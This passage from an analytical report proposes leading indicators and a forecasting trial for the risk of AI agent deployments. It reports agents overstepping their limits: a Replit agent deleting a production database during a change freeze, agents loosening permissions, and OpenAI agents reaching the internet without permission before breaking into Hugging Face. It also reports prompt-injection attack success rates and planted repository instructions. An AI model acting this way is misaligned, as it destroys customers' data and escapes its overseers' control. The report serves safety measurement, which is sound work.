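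Catalogues are also much better at showing that a kind of harm exists than at showing that it has gone away. Chen and colleagues found that robot accidents were prominent in reports from 2015 to 2018 and that coverage then declined significantly, which they interpret as a shift in journalists' focus. A lack of recent robot entries therefore doesn't show that robots have become safe. Coverage of harm from agents could decline in the same way once it stops being news.

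McGregor advises governments to improve their records by collecting AI security incidents first, since governments already have procedures for security data and companies resist this collection less. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the relevant terms and create a path to federal reporting. Starting with security is politically sensible, but it could leave out accidents in which an agent with legitimate access makes a bad decision.

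## Indicators that separate risk from attention

A leading indicator of agent deployment risk has to change before harm occurs, predict that harm better than deployment growth does, stay stable when people search harder for problems, and be hard to game. The table applies these four tests to eight measures that people have treated as warnings.

| Measure | What moved it | Route to harm | Before the harm? | Better than deployment growth? | Steady when searching or reporting changes? | Hard to game? |
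|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw totals before agents | Numbering rules, a few researchers | Software flaws | Untested | Untested | No | No |
| EPSS scores | Published attack code, publicity | Software flaws with a CVE | Often | Untested, though usually better than CVSS | Partly | Partly |
| All CVEs in 2026 | AI-assisted searching | Software flaws | For about three in four attacked flaws | Untested | No | No |
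| OpenClaw's CVEs | Fame, design, one firm's backlog | Mostly software flaws | For one attacked flaw, but not for malicious add-ons | Untested | No | No |
| MCP and agent-platform CVEs | Search terms, scanning tools | Software flaws | By hours for Langflow, by months for Flowise | Untested | No | No |
| Bug bounty payouts | Rewards, scope, live events | Software flaws, some prompt injection | Unknown | Untested | No | No |
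| Car entries in the AI Incident Database | Press interest | The system's own mistakes | No | Untested, but barely tracked collisions | No | Unknown |
| Agent entries in incident catalogues | Press interest, company disclosures | All three, unevenly | No | Untested | No | No |

No measure passes every test. The most serious gap is that none of the table's source studies compares its measure with a forecast based on deployment growth alone.

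The cases also show that searching and publicity affect the totals. A numbering policy multiplied the Linux kernel's CVE count, a batch of paperwork more than doubled OpenClaw's, and press coverage kept Cruise in the car catalogue after its cars had stopped operating.

The cases differ in timing, largely because some involve single records and others involve totals. The Flowise advisory gave administrators half a year to install a patch, but they could not have learned from a monthly total that Flowise needed one. The cases also differ in whether attention changed the danger. Attackers could use Langflow's advisory as a guide, whereas a larger bounty payout harms nobody.

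EPSS comes closest to separating risk from attention, because its developers check its forecasts against sensors that work independently of the people filing CVEs. The studies of Waymo had a similar advantage because they used compulsory crash reports.

Six of the eight measures capture almost nothing about an agent's own mistakes. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, examined 72 agent incidents that caused real-world harm and found no attacker in 62. In those 62, the agent had done what its task required and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test suite connected to a live database. The sample includes only events in which an agent took the harmful action through a tool, so it excludes an ordinary break-in to a server running Langflow. The figure therefore can't show that software flaws are a minor danger, but it suggests that flaw counts miss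 a common kind of accident.

### A narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues estimated harmful chatbot conversations with a general procedure they call a pragmatic classification framework. The analyst first writes a monitoring question with four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. One of their example questions is how many incidents with injury or property damage autonomous vehicles have per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year. Writing the question first makes it harder to choose a definition later for the striking trend it produces.

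The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two successive periods, using the best evidence available. Direct measurement from an authoritative source ranks highest, followed by a combination of partial sources, and then a range from experts. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, or they can't agree, the analyst abstains. The weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure, sets the confidence in the result.

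Otherwise the two trends place the question in one of four trajectories.

| | Harm per unit of exposure falls | Harm per unit of exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding | Concentrating |

The labels describe direction, not size. Total harm can grow under "mitigating" if use grows faster than safety improves.

Mengesha and colleagues examined five questions and reached a conclusion on two, chatbots and driverless cars, calling both mitigating. US reports of incidents with driverless cars rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 incidents per million miles to 5.4. The 2025 mileage depends on Waymo's share of the industry's driving. They had two figures for that share, 49% and 68%, and used the average. Using 68% alone would give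 a 2025 rate of about 7.5, still lower than in 2024.

They abstained on AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, and deepfake investment scams. The data on financial firms show why. Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year while breaches across the sector rose by about 40%, and the fall probably came from a change in who contributed data. Nobody had a usable count of attempted attacks either, since failed ones often go unreported. The same problem will affect any estimate of exposure to prompt injection.

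### Coding agents with production access

Suppose a group of software companies wants to know whether coding agents are becoming more dangerous on production systems, the live systems that customers use. Each quarter, the companies could look at the tasks given to coding agents that can change these systems and count those in which the agent deleted, corrupted or exposed data without permission.

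The companies estimate that 400 of 2 million such tasks were harmful in the first quarter, and 1,500 of 5 million in the second. Exposure rose 2.5-fold and harm 3.75-fold, so the number of harmful tasks per million rose from 200 to 300. Both trends are upward, and the verdict is "escalating".

All four estimates could be wrong, so the analyst gives each an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate. A computer draws thousands of combinations of possible true values and calculates both trends for each, treating changes within about 5% as flat. With the invented figures, good and bad records give very different results.

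| Records | Uncertainty factors | 95% range for the change in harm per task | Weight on escalating | Weight on unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | 1.1 for harm and tasks | × 1.2 to × 1.8 | over 99% | under 1% |
| Partial logs | 1.5 for harm, 1.25 for tasks | × 0.8 to × 2.9 | 70% | 23% |
| Surveys and anecdotes | 2 for harm, 1.5 for tasks | × 0.5 to × 4.7 | 40% | 49% |

Almost all the remaining weight goes to "mitigating". In the bottom row, harm per task rises in 73% of the draws and falls in 22%. Under this method, the difference, about 51%, is the most weight that the four trajectories can share, and the rest is unclassifiable. This convention is cautious, and some managers would rather see the 73% figure.

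If the companies had complete logs, they would have good reason to withdraw the agents' production access until they found the cause. They would need better records than surveys and anecdotes to tell whether the agents had changed, but 1,500 harmful tasks in a quarter might justify restrictions regardless of the trend.

Mengesha and colleagues give no formula for choosing the uncertainty factors, so an analyst could adjust them to get a preferred verdict. The companies should set the factors before seeing the estimates. The method also treats errors in the two quarters as independent. If the logs miss half of the harmful tasks in both quarters, the trend is still right and the method overstates the uncertainty. But if the companies improved their logging between the quarters, the apparent rise may only reflect better logging, and the method will understate the uncertainty.

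### Six indicators

Classifying a past trend is easier than forecasting the next one. The six measures below could supply data for both.

| Indicator | Formula | Data source | Route to harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions per million tasks | tasks with a harmful action ÷ all tasks × 1,000,000 | Operators' logs, with audits | Agents' mistakes, successful prompt injection | Monitors miss some harm |
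| Exploited agent CVEs | agent CVEs attacked within 90 days ÷ agent CVEs published in the quarter, plus days to first attack | KEV lists, decoy servers | Software flaws | Trivial filings lower the share |
| Prevalence of flaws | deployments with a serious flaw ÷ deployments in a random sample | Scans, company inventories | Software flaws, unsafe settings | Nobody has a full list to sample |
| Attack success | targets breached within a fixed budget ÷ targets tested | Independent testers | Prompt injection | Tests go stale |
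| Cost of the next flaw | spending on a search ÷ new valid flaws found | Contests, bug bounties | Software flaws, and prompt injection if in scope | Better tools lower the cost |
| Insurance claims | agent-related claims ÷ insured deployments | Insurers | All three, once someone loses money | Claims arrive late and under other headings |

Harmful actions and insurance claims measure harm itself, so they work better as the outcome of a forecast. The other four indicators might give early warning.

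### Harmful actions in the logs

A rate of harmful actions needs a definition that different companies can apply in the same way. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents for unintended harm. In 51% of its cases the agent deletes or truncates data, in 58% it reaches beyond the files it was supposed to use, and in 23% it loosens access permissions. These categories overlap, but a company that counted only deletions would miss about half the cases.

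Single commands are also the wrong thing to count, because steps that each look harmless can cause harm together. *SABER* (2026), another test of coding agents, measures this kind of harm separately. Companies could instead judge each task by the state of their systems when it ends, and count a harmful task once, however many commands did the damage.

Some operators already have much of the necessary data. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over tens of millions of internal coding runs, and that many of these alerts came from the company's own deliberate tests. The rate is at most about 50 alerts per million runs.

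An alert rate depends on what the monitor can detect, so a company that bought a better monitor would appear to have more dangerous agents. Companies should therefore also check tasks that raised no alert. Suppose a monitor catches 200 harmful tasks out of 10 million, and reviewers find one more in a random sample of 10,000 tasks without alerts. That implies the monitor missed about 1,000 harmful tasks, five times as many as it caught, although with a single find the true number could be anywhere from about 25 to 5,600.

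### Exploited flaws and flawed deployments

The formula for exploited CVEs counts attacks within the same number of days, 90, for every flaw, but a surge of trivial filings would still lower the share of flaws that were exploited. Anyone who publishes that share should therefore also publish the number of exploited flaws.

The number of flaws attacked within 7 and 30 days is a more reliable measure of how quickly attacks follow than the median delay, which can fall merely because filings surge. All these counts are small, so changes in them may not be meaningful. VulnCheck identified 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, and a rise to 38 in the next half-year could easily happen by chance.

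The rate of serious flaws in a random sample of deployments doesn't depend on who chose to file a report, unlike type recidivism (the share of a project's flaws that repeat an earlier type), which one researcher who specializes in a single type of flaw can double. The sample has to be large to detect a modest change. If 16% of 400 deployments have a serious flaw one quarter and 12% of another 400 do the next, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 5 percentage points, so the improvement may be due to chance. With 1,600 deployments in each sample, the margin is about 2.4 points, and the same fall would be convincing.

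The testers must also keep the same tools and standard of proof. When they adopt a better scanner, they can run it alongside the old one for one quarter to see how much of the change in the count comes from the scanner. An internet scan will still miss agents behind company firewalls, which only the companies' own inventories can cover.

### Attack tests with a fixed budget

The result of an attack test depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. VentureBeat describes Anthropic's February 2026 prompt injection tests of its Claude Opus 4.6 model. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen and had extra time to reason, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

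The 200-attempt success rate can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative rate would pass 78.6% after about eight attempts. It took 200, so some cases must need only a few attempts and others a great many. A single-attempt rate from one developer is therefore not directly comparable with a 200-attempt rate from another.

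How much progress a model appears to show also depends on the test. Anthropic reported in June that its model Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside tester. In tests of coding and computer use, however, it scored between two earlier Anthropic models.

The user's request also affects how likely an attack is to succeed. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested coding agents on code repositories containing instructions planted by an attacker. When users asked the agents to run tests, the agents completed 68.7% of the tasks, but only 34.9% without the attack also succeeding. So the attack succeeded in about half of the runs that looked successful to the user.

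A fixed-budget test should specify the tasks, the agent's tools and safeguards, the number of attempts, and the attacker's tools. It should also report how many tasks the agent completed safely, because otherwise an agent that refused all work would get a perfect score.

Wang and colleagues study accidents without an attacker, which none of the above covers. Their system uses AI agents to rebuild reported incidents offline, and ordinary code checks whether harm occurred. Each incident has two versions, identical except that only one contains the hazard that the report blamed. In July 2025, for instance, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on changes. In the version with the hazard, the software tests use the production database, and in the other they use a temporary one. Current models wiped the production data in about half of the runs with the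 hazard and in none of the 15 without it.

Across 108 replications, five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the control versions. For all five models, prompt injection replications caused less harm than those without an attacker. Rerunning the set on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47, so a developer could do it before every release.

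These percentages apply only when the hazard is present. To estimate harm in ordinary use, an operator also needs to know how often agents encounter such hazards:

**harmful tasks per million = tasks with a hazard per million × chance that the agent causes harm when it meets one**

If one task in 10,000 has a hazard like Replit's and the agent handles it wrongly 25% of the time, the result is 25 harmful tasks per million. A safer model would lower the 25% error rate, which is all the replications measure. A company would make the hazard itself rarer by keeping production passwords away from its agents.

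### Prices and insurance claims

The effort needed to find the next flaw is useful mainly for comparing old and new versions of a product when both are searched in the same month, because both become easier to break as tools improve. The results of the same search can also be used to estimate how many flaws remain, using capture-recapture.

Insurance claims are an appealing indicator because they reflect losses large enough for someone to seek compensation. So far, they show little loss from AI. In Allianz's annual survey of the risks that worry businesses, AI rose from tenth place in 2025 to second in 2026, according to the insurer's *AI Risk*. Yet LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), a reprint of a company press release, reports that AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss in current claims data.

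The claims data are too poor to show whether the gap means that businesses worry too much. Allianz points out that insurers may record AI losses as cyber, product liability or crime claims. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, adds that most insurers are not yet set up to track them. Hinton's *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026) reports that another insurer, AXA XL, described four AI losses, including a data breach and an outage at an AI provider, that would each involve different policies.

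The denominator, the number of agent deployments, is also missing. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for insurers, estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is "silent", meaning that it falls under existing policies that were not priced for it. A RAND study of insurers' filings, described in Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings* (2026), found that most insurers had not stated a position on AI losses. An insurer that never asks whether customers use agents cannot count their deployments or the resulting claims.

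Even claims labelled as AI may have nothing to do with agents. Allianz's examples include shareholders who sued executives for misleading statements about AI. Insurers could help by asking customers at each renewal how many agents they run, and by asking on each claim form whether an agent took part in the events. When insurers start doing this, the number of recorded claims will jump, so analysts should start a new series at that date.

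Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers pool their records, as they did for anaesthesia malpractice in the Closed Claims Project, whose data led to new safety measures. Claims would still arrive months or years after the harm, so they can rarely be used as an early warning, though they can help confirm one from another indicator.

### A forecasting trial

A trial could test whether any of the four candidate indicators improves a forecast. A group of operators would share quarterly figures with an independent organiser. Before the trial began, they would fix the definition of a harmful task, the attack tests, the sampling method and the formula that turns each indicator into a forecast. They would also settle questions that Sidhu and colleagues list as open, such as whether a failure that recurs across many deployments counts as one event or many.

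At the end of each quarter, the organiser would publish two forecasts of the next quarter's harmful tasks. The baseline uses only deployment growth:

**baseline forecast = harmful tasks this quarter × expected growth in tasks**

The other forecast starts from the baseline and adjusts it for an indicator. Suppose operators recorded 100 harmful tasks and expect to run 50% more tasks next quarter. The baseline is 150. Attacks in the fixed-budget test have become less successful, so the adjusted forecast is 120. If 130 harmful tasks then occur, the baseline is wrong by 20 and the adjusted forecast by 10:

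**improvement = 1 − (10 ÷ 20) = 50%**

A single good quarter is weak evidence that an indicator works. If each quarter were a coin toss, a worthless indicator would beat the baseline in at least six of eight quarters about 14% of the time, and in at least seven about 3.5% of the time. With four such candidates, the chance that at least one beats the baseline in seven or more quarters is about 13%. The organiser would therefore need to confirm any winner on later quarters, as Moore did with his economic indicators.

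Adding operators would help less than it seems because their results would not be fully independent. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models underlie more than 80% of deployments, so one bad model update could raise harm at most of the operators in the same quarter.

The forecasts should include ranges so that the organiser can check their calibration as well as their average error. The organiser should publish every forecast before the quarter begins and every miss after it ends, including false alarms and rises in harm that came without warning. If operators could withdraw their bad quarters, the indicators would look more accurate than they are.

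The same trial could test whether an indicator reflects how hard people search for flaws. The organiser would choose half of the participating products at random, pay for an extra month of flaw-hunting in that half, and keep all findings private until the month is over. The code would stay the same in both halves, so any difference between them during that month would come from the search. The number of filed flaws would probably jump in the searched half, but prevalence in a random sample should not, provided that the samplers use their usual tools and don't see the findings.

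It is harder to test whether operators would game an indicator, because participants have little reason to cheat in a trial with nothing at stake. Once insurers set premiums by an indicator, an operator could cut its rate of harmful tasks by 90% by splitting each large task into ten small ones. Auditors would need to check how operators count tasks as carefully as they check the harm.

### Private data, stale tests and rare disasters

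Operators may object that the number of tasks their agents run is a trade secret, and the laws on AI incident reports do not require them to disclose it. Companies could instead report only growth, which is enough for the baseline, by setting their first quarter to 100 and reporting later quarters relative to that. An independent organiser could also hold the actual numbers and publish only combined rates. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers obtain usage data from model suppliers, which would provide a check on operators' reports.

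Voluntary participation is the harder problem, because companies with poor records have the most reason to stay out. The trial's average rate would therefore probably be lower than the industry's. Trends among the participants could still be accurate if the same companies stayed in throughout. Insurers or large customers could bring in some of the reluctant companies by making participation a condition of doing business.

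Attack tests become less useful as developers learn them. Wang and colleagues have released their replications, so a developer could train a model on those exact incidents and get a better score without making the model more careful elsewhere. Testers can keep some tests secret and replace part of the set each quarter with newly reported incidents, though this may change how difficult the set is.

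Running an old model on the new tests helps distinguish real improvement from a new model having learned the old tests. Suppose a new model fails 5% of last year's tests and 25% of this year's. If last year's model also fails 25% of this year's tests, the new model has probably just learned the old ones. If last year's model fails 50%, the improvement is real, though smaller than the old tests suggested. This works only if developers keep old models available to testers.

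The objection about rare disasters is partly right, because no trial of this size could show that an indicator forecasts them. If operators see no disaster in 10 million tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10 million, which would mean about 300 disasters a year at a billion tasks a year. Smaller tests leave even more uncertainty. Wang and colleagues calculate that a model that causes no harm in 15 runs of a replication could still have a harm rate as high as 20%, and that 30 runs without harm lower that limit only to 11%.

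The usual remedy is to count near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. But nobody has shown, in AI or in process safety, that frequent small events predict rare large ones, so a general count of near misses could mislead as badly as a count of CVEs. A near miss is more informative if it shares a mechanism with the disaster people want to predict. For example, OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. If every developer counted such escapes per thousand test runs, using the same definition, the rate would at least measure the relevant hazard, and there might be enough escapes to show a trend before the next break-in.
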